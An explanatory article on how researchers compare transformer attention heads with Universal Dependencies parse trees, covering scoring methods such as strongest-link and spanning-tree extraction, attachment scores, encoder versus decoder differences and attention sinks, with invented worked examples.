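# Attention heads that track syntactic dependencies in transformer language models, and how to measure their match with parse trees

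## What are dependency trees and attention heads, and why compare them?

A dependency tree records the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the one word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun or a subject to its verb. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It also links words, using numbers that set how much the model uses each word when processing another. Annotators build the trees by following rules written by linguists, while the links in an attention head are learned from raw text, in which subjects and objects aren't labeled. Since 2018, researchers have compared the two to find out whether some heads learn to track grammatical relations without being explicitly trained to.

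### Dependency trees

Take the sentence "The old dog chased cats." Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for annotating grammar in the same way across languages, gives it this tree:

| Word | Parent | Relation | What the relation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | det | determiner of a noun |
| old | dog | amod | adjective that modifies a noun |
| dog | chased | nsubj | subject of a verb |
| chased | (none) | root | main predicate of the sentence |
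| cats | chased | obj | object of a verb |

Each row except the root's is an edge between a dependent, on the left, and its parent. The usual notation puts the parent first, so the subject edge is nsubj(chased, dog). Linguists call the parent the "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. A word can have several dependents, as "dog" and "chased" do here, but only one parent. A sentence of n words therefore has one root and n − 1 edges. The edges never form a cycle, so following them from parent to parent always leads to the root. The labels come from a fixed list of 37 relations, which *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) defines one by one, along with the theory behind the scheme.

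Convention partly determines which of two words counts as the parent. UD links content words first, then attaches function words to them. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", an example that de Marneffe and colleagues use, "room" depends on "chased", and "from" depends on "room" through the relation case. Many other dependency grammars would make the preposition the noun's parent, according to the guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*. The same guidelines treat the items in a coordination like "buy and eat" as equals in principle, but make the first one the parent because a tree cannot show equality. An attention head that linked "chased" to "from" would therefore lose points against a UD tree, even though many grammarians recognise that connection.

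A treebank is a collection of sentences with a tree for each. UD began in January 2015 with 10 treebanks, and by November 2025 it had 339, in 186 languages, according to the release list in Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) catalogues the next release, which holds about 2.3 million sentences. The trees were made in different ways. The Universal Dependencies home page describes a Breton treebank that annotators made by hand, a Danish one converted from an older treebank, and a collection of Czech poetry that people corrected after a parser (a program that predicts trees) produced the first version. Much of the work on attention uses the English PUD treebank, which has 1,000 human-annotated sentences from online news and Wikipedia.

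Other studies use a parser instead of human annotation, which lets them cover far more text. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, a survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), tabulated seven early studies of attention and syntax, at least four of which used automatic parses for some or all of their data. Parsers make mistakes, though. On English PUD, a leading parser of 2017 found the right parent for about 88% of words. A score against parser output therefore measures agreement with the parser, including its mistakes. This probably makes little difference for determiners, which parsers seldom get wrong, but it matters more for long-distance relations between clauses.

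### Attention heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Only attention, therefore, can move information from one token's vector to another's.

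Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set out how a head works. The head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by each of them yields three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair, and the head turns the scores into weights:

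$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the length of a single query or key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so every weight is positive and every row sums to 1. With T tokens, A is a T-by-T matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the attention weight from token i to token j.

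Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In the original model d was 64, so the unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Softmax over numbers that far apart puts almost all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made the gradient too small for the model to learn from.

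As an invented example, suppose a head's scores for "dog", after the division, are 0 for "The", 1 for "old", 0 for "dog" itself, 3 for "chased" and 1 for "cats". Softmax turns these scores into the row of weights 0.036, 0.099, 0.036, 0.730 and 0.099. The largest weight is on "chased", the parent of "dog" in the UD tree.

For each token, the head multiplies every value vector by the matching attention weight and adds up the results, so in the example the output for "dog" is 73% the value vector of "chased". The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector the token already had. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much a token draws from each position, and the value matrix determines what information is passed along. Comparisons with parse trees nearly always use only the weights.

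Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "chased" already contains some information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on that position is not quite the same as a large weight on the word itself. Mareček and Rosa (2018) raised this problem at the start of the research, in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, and most later researchers have worked without solving it.

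### Encoders, decoders and the number of heads

The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the source sentence, and every token in it could attend to every other, before or after it. The decoder produced the translation one token at a time, so it had to be prevented from attending to tokens it had not yet produced. A causal mask did this by setting the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

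Later language models mostly kept only the encoder or the decoder. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder trained to fill in hidden words. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only models trained to predict the next token. In an encoder, "dog" and "chased" can attend to each other, so a head can show the subject edge in either direction. In a decoder, the causal mask prevents "dog" from attending to "chased", which comes later, but "chased" can still attend to "dog". A decoder head can therefore show any edge of the tree, but only through attention from the later word to the earlier one.

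The encoder of the original transformer had 6 layers of 8 heads, or 48 heads. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200. Each head produces one matrix of attention weights per sentence. For the five words of the example sentence, excluding the special tokens that BERT adds, BERT-large produces 384 matrices of 25 weights each. That gives 9,600 weights to compare with the tree's four edges. Some will match the tree by chance, so a match means little until it is compared with a baseline.

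### Why a head might learn a grammatical relation

A dependency tree and an attention matrix have nearly the same form. The tree can also be written as a T-by-T matrix, with a single 1 in each word's row to mark its parent and zeros elsewhere. In an attention matrix, that 1 is spread over several columns. The two differ in other ways too. The root of a tree has no parent, but its row of attention weights must still sum to 1. A head's strongest links can form a loop, which a tree does not allow, and a head does not label its links.

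Attention heads may also resemble dependency trees in more than form, because tracking syntax helps a model predict words. A model predicting the verb in "The dogs by the gate ..." does better if it can tell that the subject is "dogs" and not "gate", since the verb has to be plural. Attention can link subject and verb in a single step, however far apart they are, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to pass information along word by word. A head that reliably carried information from subject to verb would lower the model's prediction error, and training reinforces whatever does that. The heads need not match UD, though, because the model could get the same benefit from a scheme no linguist has described, or by dividing the work among a dozen heads.

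In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues noted that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure, but they showed only a few example plots. The first attempts to extract whole trees came in 2018, in two papers on translation models at the same workshop in Brussels.

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained seven models to translate from English into other languages, including Czech and Chinese, and derived a tree for each PUD sentence from each of the 48 encoder heads in each model. The best head, in the English-to-Chinese model, gave 38.87% of words the right parent. Random trees scored 10.1%, and a chain that joins each word to its neighbour scored 35.08%. The best head's lead over the chain was under four points, which is small for the best of 336 heads. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the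 higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next one, so a good part of the score came from adjacency.

Mareček and Rosa averaged the 16 heads in each layer of an English-to-German model, then combined the averages across all six layers. From the result they built two trees for each of 42 sentences, one that divides the sentence into nested phrases and one that links word to word. They thought the word-to-word trees strongly resembled standard dependency trees, with content words at the centre of phrases and function words at the edges, but they gave no score. They could not find a sensible way to give the links a direction. Because they averaged the heads, their trees also could not show whether any particular head had specialised.

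Researchers turned to BERT in 2019. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that BERT's heads learn syntactic relations implicitly and that the attention between two words corresponds to the dependency between them. They found this correspondence for certain relations in certain heads, but not for whole trees.

### Matching, carrying information, being used

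"This head tracks subjects" can mean at least three different things, and the literature has not always kept them apart.

Saying that a head tracks a dependency can mean that its attention matches the parse tree. Across a treebank, the head's attention from a subject peaks at its verb more often than a trivial guess would predict. Because this claim is about attention weights and annotations, anyone with the model and the treebank can check it without training anything.

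Attention can carry information about the tree without matching it. If a head's row for every subject peaked on the word just after the subject's verb, the head would score zero on nsubj, but a reader who knew the pattern could still find every verb. The information may also be spread over many heads, none of which shows a clear pattern on its own. To extract it, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that learns to predict the tree from the attention weights. But the probe learns from annotated trees too, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from information in the weights.

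It can also mean that the model uses the information, which neither a match nor a successful probe can establish. Attention weights set the proportions in which a head mixes value vectors, but they don't determine what those vectors contain. If a head's value vectors were all close to zero, its weights could match every subject edge in the treebank while the head contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means disabling the head or making its attention uniform, then checking whether the model gets worse, preferably at grammar in particular. A model could also depend heavily on syntax stored in its token vectors without having any head whose weights resemble a tree.

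There is much less evidence on use than on the other two. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that 81% of the work was purely observational. About 69% of the papers looked only at English, and 58% of the individual results came from BERT and its variants.

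## How is a head's attention scored against a parse tree?

To score a head, a researcher runs a sentence through the model, saves the head's attention weights, reduces them to a matrix with one row and one column per word, reads links between words from that matrix, and counts how many of those links are edges in the annotated tree. Every step after the first involves a choice, and researchers have chosen differently, so the unlabeled attachment scores (UAS) reported in two papers may not be comparable.

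### From tokens to words

BERT's input begins with a marker token and ends with a separator. Neither is a word in the parse tree, so most researchers delete their rows and columns from the attention matrix before scoring. This can remove much of a head's attention. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to the separator. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual pattern doesn't apply. If so, deleting its column can create a link where the head had none, because the largest weight left in a word's row counts as the head's prediction even though it may be tiny.

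They also note that ignoring the boundary tokens barely changes the accuracy of most heads. This offers limited reassurance, because they measure accuracy for a relation only on words that take part in it. The score therefore excludes words outside the relation, where ignoring the boundary tokens most changes how the head's attention is interpreted.

The next problem is that the model's tokens are often pieces of words. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data. Their solution, which most later work has adopted, is to add up the weights over the pieces of the word that receives attention, and to average over the pieces of the word that attends. If word I consists of one set of tokens and word J of another, the word-level weight is

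$$W_{IJ} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J} A_{ij}$$

where |I| is the number of pieces in I. Suppose a tokenizer splits "chased" into "chas" and "ed". If "cats" gives .45 to the first piece and .25 to the second, its weight on the whole word is .70. If "chas" gives .80 to "dog" and "ed" gives .40, the weight from "chased" to "dog" is .60. Each row of the new matrix still sums to 1 (before anyone deletes the boundary tokens), since it is an average of rows that do.

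Htut and colleagues instead summed the weights over the pieces of both words, so the row for a word split into three pieces sums to 3. This doesn't change which word in the row has the largest weight, but it can change a spanning tree, because building the tree involves comparing weights from different rows. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided the problem by training their translation models on whole words, with a vocabulary of 100,000 per language.

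### The strongest-link rule

Suppose that, after these steps, an encoder head has the following invented weights for "The old dog chased cats." Each row shows the weights for one attending word.

| | The | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | .10 | .50 | .30 | .05 | .05 |
| old | .10 | .10 | .70 | .05 | .05 |
| dog | .05 | .10 | .10 | .70 | .05 |
| chased | .05 | .05 | .60 | .10 | .20 |
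| cats | .05 | .05 | .10 | .70 | .10 |

The strongest-link rule links each word to the other word with the largest weight in its row. Here the links are The → old, old → dog, dog → chased, chased → dog and cats → chased.

To read from dependent to parent, the researcher checks whether the link in each dependent's row goes to its parent. The links for "old", "dog" and "cats" are correct, but the link for "The" goes to "old" instead of "dog", so the head matches 3 of the 4 edges. This reading ignores the row for "chased" because it is the root and has no parent.

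In the parent-to-dependent direction, the test is whether the parent's largest attention weight is on the dependent. For the edge det(dog, The), the largest weight in the row for "dog" is on "chased", so the head misses the edge. It misses the amod edge for the same reason. The largest weight in the row for "chased" is on "dog", so the head finds the subject edge but misses the object edge, for a score of 1 of 4. No head could find more than 2 of the 4 edges in this direction, because the sentence has only two parents and each has only one largest weight.

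Clark and colleagues scored both directions and kept the better one for each relation. For nearly every relation they list, attention from dependent to parent scored higher, which they attributed to parents sometimes having several dependents. The exception was the object of a preposition, where the preposition attends to its noun. Which direction a head is credited with depends partly on the annotation scheme. Clark and colleagues used Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme in which the preposition is the noun's parent, but UD reverses that edge, so the same attention would count as dependent to parent.

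*Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions for BERT, accepting an edge if either one matches. Its formula for the second direction compares the values in a column of the attention matrix, so it tests which word attends most to a given word, rather than which word that word attends to most. The two tests can give different results because the matrix's rows sum to 1 and its columns don't.

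*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) combines the two directions before choosing a link. It keeps the larger of the two weights for each pair of words, then predicts each word's parent as the other word with the highest resulting value. In the example, "chased" and "old" tie as the predicted parent of "dog", because the weight from "dog" to its parent, "chased", and the weight from its dependent, "old", to "dog" are both .70. A rule that ignores the direction of attention can therefore return a word's dependent as its parent, even when the head's attention patterns for the two are quite different.

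### The spanning-tree rule

In the example, the strongest links of "dog" and "chased" form a loop. The spanning-tree rule considers only complete trees and picks the one whose links have the greatest total weight. Raganato and Tiedemann built their trees this way, using the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which mathematicians had developed in the 1960s. With the root given, the algorithm runs as follows:

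1. For every word except the root, take the heaviest link to a possible parent.
2. If the links contain no loop, they form the heaviest tree, and the algorithm stops.
3. If there is a loop, treat its words as a single unit. Give each link from a word in the loop to a word outside it a new score: its weight minus the weight of the link that it would replace.
4. Repeat from the first step with the smaller set of units, then unpack the loop, dropping the link that the chosen outside link replaces.

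If "chased" is the root and each word's weights come from its own row, the example ends at the second step because the links from "The", "old", "dog" and "cats" contain no loop. Their total weight is .50 + .70 + .70 + .70 = 2.60, and the tree has the same 3 correct edges as before.

The rest of the algorithm matters when the strongest links form a loop. Suppose the row for "old" is .60, .10, .20, .05, .05, so that its strongest link is to "The". Now "The" and "old" point at each other, and the strongest-link rule finds only 2 of 4 edges. To break the loop, the algorithm can replace The → old (.50) with The → dog (.30), which lowers the total by .20, or old → The (.60) with old → dog (.20), which lowers it by .40. It makes the first replacement because that lowers the total less. This gives "The" its correct parent, and the resulting tree has a total of 2.30 and 3 correct edges.

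The researcher has to supply the root because the attention weights don't mark it. The row for "chased" has a strongest link, just as every other row does. One could try every word as the root and keep the heaviest tree. This would narrowly work in the original example, where the best tree with "chased" as root weighs 2.60 and the best with "dog" as root weighs 2.50. But if "chased" had put .75 on "dog" and only .05 on "cats", the tree rooted in "dog" would have weighed 2.65 and been chosen instead. The search tends to pick whichever word has the weakest link as the root, and that may have little to do with grammar.

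Raganato and Tiedemann, Htut and colleagues, and Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (*Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, 2020) therefore all took the root from the annotated tree. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this by setting the root's row to zero. Htut and colleagues acknowledged that using the annotated root might raise their scores slightly, but noted that it would do so for every model they compared.

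The direction of the links also matters in a tree. Htut and colleagues drew each link from the attending word to the attended word and started from the root, so a parent in their trees is the word that attends. In the original example, this orientation recovers only 2 of the 4 edges, even if the scoring doesn't count direction.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, wanted a method that would work whichever way a head attends. They multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction, which in matrix notation is

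$$S = W \circ W^{T}, \qquad S_{ij} = W_{ij}\,W_{ji}$$

and they likened the product to the joint probability that the parent attends to the dependent and the dependent to the parent. S is symmetric, so the heaviest tree has the same total whatever its root. That makes the root unnecessary, as long as the scoring ignores direction too. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, use the same product and take an undirected tree from it.

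For the original example, the largest products are .42 for dog–chased, .14 for chased–cats, .07 for old–dog and .05 for The–old. These four pairs form a tree, again with 3 correct edges out of 4. But the product favours pairs that attend to each other. If a dependent puts .90 on its parent and gets .01 back, their product is .009, which is lower than the .01 for two words that put .10 on each other. A head that tracks a relation in only one direction, which Clark and colleagues found to be common, may therefore score badly. In decoder-only models, the causal mask sets one of the two weights between any pair of different words to zero, so their product is always zero.

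### UAS, UUAS and LAS

Parser developers had standard scores long before anyone applied them to attention. Write p(i) for the true parent of word i, p̂(i) for the predicted one, and N for the number of words scored. The unlabelled attachment score is

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{p}(i) = p(i)\}|}{N}$$

The example scores 3/4, or 75%, if N leaves out the root. The official script for UD parsers also counts the root, since a parser has to find it. If a researcher supplies the root, one answer per sentence is automatically correct, and the example scores 4/5, or 80%. In a 20-word sentence, that answer accounts for 5 percentage points, probably about half of the 10.1% that Raganato and Tiedemann's random trees scored.

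The labelled attachment score requires the relation to be right too. With l(i) and l̂(i) for the true and predicted labels,

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{p}(i) = p(i) \ \text{and}\ \hat{l}(i) = l(i)\}|}{N}$$

If a method found the three correct parents in the example but labelled "cats" a subject, its LAS would be 2/4. A single head doesn't produce labels, so work on attention rarely uses this score. Limisiewicz and colleagues got labels by choosing a set of heads for each relation and combining each set into one matrix. For every pair of words, they kept the largest weight across these matrices and recorded its relation. The resulting spanning tree was labelled, but fewer than half of the correctly attached words had the right label.

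The undirected score, UUAS, compares unordered pairs. If U is the set of true edges without direction and Û the set of predicted ones,

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{|\hat{U} \cap U|}{|U|}$$

UUAS is never lower than UAS over the same non-root words, because every correct parent is also a correct pair. For a tree, the gain comes from edges that the method found but gave the wrong direction. Strongest links also gain because the root's row now counts and an edge can be found from either of its two words. UUAS is therefore more lenient for strongest links than for a tree, which can contain only n − 1 edges.

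### Best-head scores

Most research on attention asks about one relation at a time. Let E_r be the set of edges with relation r, each written as a pair (i, j) in the direction that the researcher has chosen to read. The score of head h for that relation is

$$\text{recall}(h, r) = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in E_r : j = \arg\max_{k \neq i} W^{h}_{ik}\}|}{|E_r|}$$

and the best-head score is the highest value that any head reaches:

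$$\text{best}(r) = \max_{h}\ \text{recall}(h, r)$$

Apart from differences in direction, three papers report this same measure under different names. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) call it "accuracy" in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Limisiewicz and colleagues call it "dependency accuracy", and Sashida and colleagues report it for each relation as "UAS". "Recall" describes it best, because the denominator contains only the true edges of one relation.

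Chen and colleagues needed one number for a whole model so that they could follow it through training. For each relation they chose the head with the highest recall, then averaged over relations in proportion to their frequency:

$$\text{aggregate} = \frac{\sum_r |E_r|\ \text{best}(r)}{\sum_r |E_r|}$$

They called the result UAS. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used the same score and name for decoder-only models in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. Because each relation is weighted by its number of edges, common relations affect UAS most. In Sashida and colleagues' data, the best head in BERT-large matches 89.3% of case edges but only 31.3% of obl edges, which link a verb to a noun phrase such as "on the chair". With 17,417 case edges and 9,150 obl edges, the weighted average of the two is 69%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

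The aggregate is calculated like a UAS, as the number of correct parents divided by the number of words, but it uses the annotated tree to choose which head predicts each word's parent. For example, the tree labels "cats" as obj, so the head that is best at objects supplies its predicted parent. A parser has to find the parent without knowing the relation, and much of the difficulty is in choosing between candidates that are each plausible under some relation. The aggregate's links also don't have to form a tree, so they can contain loops.

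With a fixed reading direction, the aggregate can't fall below the score of the best single head over all relations together, because the head chosen for each relation does at least as well on it as any other head. Clark and colleagues found that the best single head in BERT-base scored 34.5% over all relations, although several relations had heads with recall above 80%. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) reports a UAS of about 95% for GPT-4o used as a parser on the English Web Treebank. Because the aggregate chooses the best head for each relation separately, a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model's attention parses nearly two-thirds as well as GPT-4o.

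### High recall, low precision

Recall for one relation also leaves out every link that the head makes elsewhere. For example, an invented head might link each word in "The dog slept because a cat had left the room" to the next noun on its right, or to the nearest noun on its left if no noun follows.

| Word | Head's link | True parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog | det |
| dog | cat | slept | nsubj |
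| slept | cat | (none) | root |
| because | cat | left | mark |
| a | cat | cat | det |
| cat | room | left | nsubj |
| had | room | left | aux |
| left | room | slept | advcl |
| the | room | room | det |
| room | cat | left | obj |

The head links each of the sentence's three determiners to the right noun, so its recall for det is 100%. But only three of its ten links lead from a word to its parent, so its precision is 30%. Someone who saw only the attention weights could not tell that the → room is a grammatical edge and had → room is not. Calling the head a "determiner head" would be misleading, because it links every word to the next noun, and that is the right answer only for determiners.

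If a second head finds both subjects and a third finds the remaining four edges, the aggregate for this sentence is 9 out of 9, or 100%. It would still be 100% if every other link from the three heads were wrong. The first head links "had" to "room", and the third links it to "left". The aggregate uses the third head's link because the tree labels the relation aux, whereas a parser would have to choose between the two links.

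Recall and precision differ this much only when a score covers just some of the words. Over the whole sentence, every word has one link and every word but the root has one parent, so the two are nearly the same (3/9 and 3/10 for the first head). False links automatically lower a single head's UAS, since a wrong link for one word is also a missed edge.

Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to disable heads one at a time, so they gave each head a score of this kind, the share of all words whose strongest link matches a true edge between a dependent and its parent, whatever the relation. The invented head would score 30%. A low score is hard to interpret because it may come from a head that links words indiscriminately, or from one that tracks a single relation perfectly and attends to a boundary token the rest of the time. The two look alike once the boundary tokens are deleted. Separating them would require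 a threshold on the weight or a "no link" option, and the usual scores have neither.

### Annotation, selection and a comparison of studies

Researchers also have some freedom in what they count as a true edge. Clark and colleagues found a head that links possessives to the "'s" rather than to the noun before it, and they counted that as correct. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the UD trees when scoring single relations. They made forms of "be" the root in sentences like "cat is an animal", treated the "there" of "there is a spoon" as a subject, and attached each item in a list to the one before it. The changes raised the accuracy of their combined heads on subjects, in the parent-to-dependent direction, from 70.1% to 76.0%. Changing the trees is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the attention does, but it would make a test of whether attention matches UD circular. They left the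 trees unmodified when they calculated UAS and LAS.

Choosing the best head and scoring it on the same sentences inflates the result, because the highest score among hundreds of heads is partly luck. The effect must be small for common relations but may not be for rare ones. In Htut and colleagues' results, the percentages for csubj, a clause that serves as a subject, are all multiples of 1/27, so their treebank apparently has only 27 such edges. Each edge changes a head's score by almost four percentage points, and BERT-large has 384 heads to choose from. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this inflation by choosing heads on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from European Parliament proceedings and testing them on PUD. Ten sentences were enough to select heads that, on average, beat a positional baseline for relations other than those between clauses.

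The table compares the main choices. In the last column, "same" means that the best head was chosen on the same text used to score it.

| Study | Link or tree | Direction | Annotation | Heads chosen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raganato and Tiedemann | Tree, root supplied | Counts | English PUD | Same |
| Voita and colleagues | Link | Each scored separately | Automatic parses (CoreNLP) | Same |
| Clark and colleagues | Link | Each scored separately | *Wall Street Journal*, Stanford Dependencies | Same |
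| Htut and colleagues | Both; root supplied for trees | Ignored | English PUD | Same |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Both; root supplied for trees | Each scored separately for links; averaged, then counts, for trees | PUD in nine languages, modified for links | Separate text |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | Tree from products | Ignored | PUD in 18 languages | Same |
| Chen and colleagues | Link, then aggregate | Larger of the two weights | *Wall Street Journal*, Stanford Dependencies | Same |
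| Samuel and colleagues | Undirected tree from products | Ignored | English UD | Same |
| Sashida and colleagues | Link | Ignored | English Web Treebank | Same |

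## How does the scoring change for models that only look backwards?

Researchers designed most of these scores for encoders. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask lets the later word in each pair attend to the earlier one but not the reverse, so word order determines whether the parent attends to the dependent or the dependent attends to the parent.

### Word order sets the direction

English determiners are the clearest case. The English Web Treebank has 19,371 det edges, and according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, the determiner comes before its parent in all of them, at an average distance of 1.64 words. A GPT-2 head can therefore link the two only by attending from the noun back to the determiner. In "The dog", the vector for "dog" can include information from "The", but the vector for "The" is the same whatever noun follows.

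English subjects usually come before their verbs, so the verb, which is the parent, attends to its dependent. Objects usually come after the verb, so the dependent attends to the parent. But the order can vary within a relation. In "From the AP comes this story", from the same treebank, the subject follows its verb and has to attend back to it. The position of clauses varies more. In an example from Sashida and colleagues, "If someone committed a crime against humanity, prosecute the person", the dependent clause comes first, so "prosecute" would attend to "committed". If the clause came last, "committed" would attend to "prosecute". A head that reliably handled only one of these orders would still miss every edge in the other.

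Reading a decoder head in one fixed direction therefore splits some relations in two. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019), an early study of GPT-2 small, calculated its score three ways: with the attending word as the parent, with the attended word as the parent, and with either as the parent. Later work on decoders mostly ignores direction, though it can do so in more than one way.

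### Two rules on one matrix

Suppose a decoder head has these invented weights for the example sentence:

| | The | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | | |
| old | .10 | .90 | | | |
| dog | .40 | .50 | .10 | | |
| chased | .10 | .05 | .75 | .10 | |
| cats | .10 | .05 | .20 | .55 | .10 |

Sashida and colleagues take the largest weight in each word's row. They count an edge as found if the later of its two words has its largest weight on the earlier one:

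$$\hat{\jmath}(i) = \arg\max_{j \le i} W_{ij}, \qquad \text{edge } \{i,j\} \text{ with } j < i \text{ is found if } \hat{\jmath}(i) = j$$

Call this the later-word rule. Aoyama and Wilcox instead predict a parent for every word by comparing all of its links, both those from the word and those to it:

$$\hat{p}(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i} \max(W_{ij}, W_{ji})$$

Call this the any-link rule. It is the rule that Chen and colleagues used on BERT, except that in a decoder one of the two weights is always zero. The two rules give different links for the example:

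| Word | Later-word rule | Any-link rule | True parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | dog | dog |
| old | old | dog | dog |
| dog | old | chased | chased |
| chased | dog | dog | (none) |
| cats | chased | chased | chased |

The later-word rule finds 3 of the 4 edges. It misses the determiner edge because "dog" has two dependents before it and the rule keeps only one link from each word, in this case the link to "old". The any-link rule finds all 4. "The" has no earlier word to attend to, but its heaviest incoming link, at .40, comes from "dog", which identifies "dog" as its parent.

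### Ceilings

No head could have scored above 3 out of 4 under the later-word rule. The rule counts one prediction per word, so a head can find at most one edge for each word that has a parent or dependent before it. In "He sat on the chair", the tree links "chair" to "sat", "on" and "the", which all come before it, but a head can find only one of those edges. It can also find the edge between "sat" and "He", so the ceiling for any single head is 2 of 4.

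Best-head scores suffer less, since one head can supply the determiners and another the prepositions. For a single relation r, the ceiling is

$$\text{ceiling}(r) = \frac{\text{number of different later words in } E_r}{|E_r|}$$

The highest possible score falls below 100% when several dependents with the same label come before one parent. "The big old dog" has two amod edges, both with "dog" as the later word, so even a perfect adjective head could match only one of them and would score 50%. This doesn't affect direct objects in English, because each object normally follows its verb and attends to it from its own row of the attention matrix.

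The any-link rule has no ceiling. A head could find every edge of any tree if its weights on the edges decreased with each step away from the root and the rest of each word's attention went to the word itself, where the rule ignores it. The invented matrix comes close to this pattern, with weights of .75 and .55 on the two edges that touch the root and .50 and .40 on the two below them.

Real heads may not fit the rule this well. Suppose the row for "dog" were .15, .80, .05, as it might be in a head that specialises in adjectives. The heaviest link at "dog" would then be the one to "old" (.80) rather than the one from "chased" (.75), so the rule would name the adjective as the noun's parent. The head would score 3 of 4, missing the subject edge because it attended too strongly to the adjective.

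### Rows of different length

The any-link rule also compares weights that are not quite on the same scale. Every row sums to 1, but the row for the tenth word has 10 entries and the row for the thousandth has 1,000. Aoyama and Wilcox consider the tenth word in a context of 1,024. If attention were spread evenly, each weight in that word's row would be .1, while the weights it received from later words would average about .002, giving links to earlier words a fiftyfold advantage.

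They tried rescaling the weights, got similar results, and reported the unscaled scores. The similarity is less surprising than it seems from the fiftyfold figure, because a word's true parent is always in the same sentence, so the rows being compared are usually of similar length. For example, if every word in a 25-word sentence at the start of the context spread its attention evenly, the tenth word would give a weight of .1 to itself and to each earlier word, and would receive about .06 on average from the later words in the sentence.

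Rescaling can also break one edge while repairing another. A simple version multiplies each weight by the number of entries in its row. This changes no links in the original example. In the version with the adjective head, the weight from "chased" to "dog" rises to 3.0, above the 2.4 between "dog" and "old", which recovers the subject. But the .10 weight from "cats" to "The" becomes .50, while the .15 weight from "dog" to "The" becomes only .45. "The" now gets "cats" as its parent, so the score is 3 of 4 with or without rescaling.

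### Attention sinks

In most decoder-only models, a large part of the attention goes to the first token, called an attention sink, even if that token is not a special marker. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its weight on the first token, averaged over sequences of 64 tokens, exceeded .3. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B had one. The text does not have to be grammatical, since the figures were still 70% and 91% with randomly chosen tokens as input.

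The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes how a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put that weight somewhere. Under a causal mask, the initial tokens are the only ones that every token in the sequence can attend to, which makes them a convenient place for it. Two findings by Gu and colleagues fit this account. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little to the output. And when they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

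A sink can completely hide a pattern from the scoring. Suppose the example head put .60 of every word's attention on a marker at the start of the sentence and divided the other .40 in the same proportions as before. The row for "chased" would be .60 for the marker, then .04, .02, .30 and .04. Every word's strongest link would go to the marker, which is not in the tree, so the head would score 0 of 4 under either rule if the marker counted as a candidate. Deleting the marker's column would restore the scores of 3 and 4, because the proportions among the real words would be unchanged.

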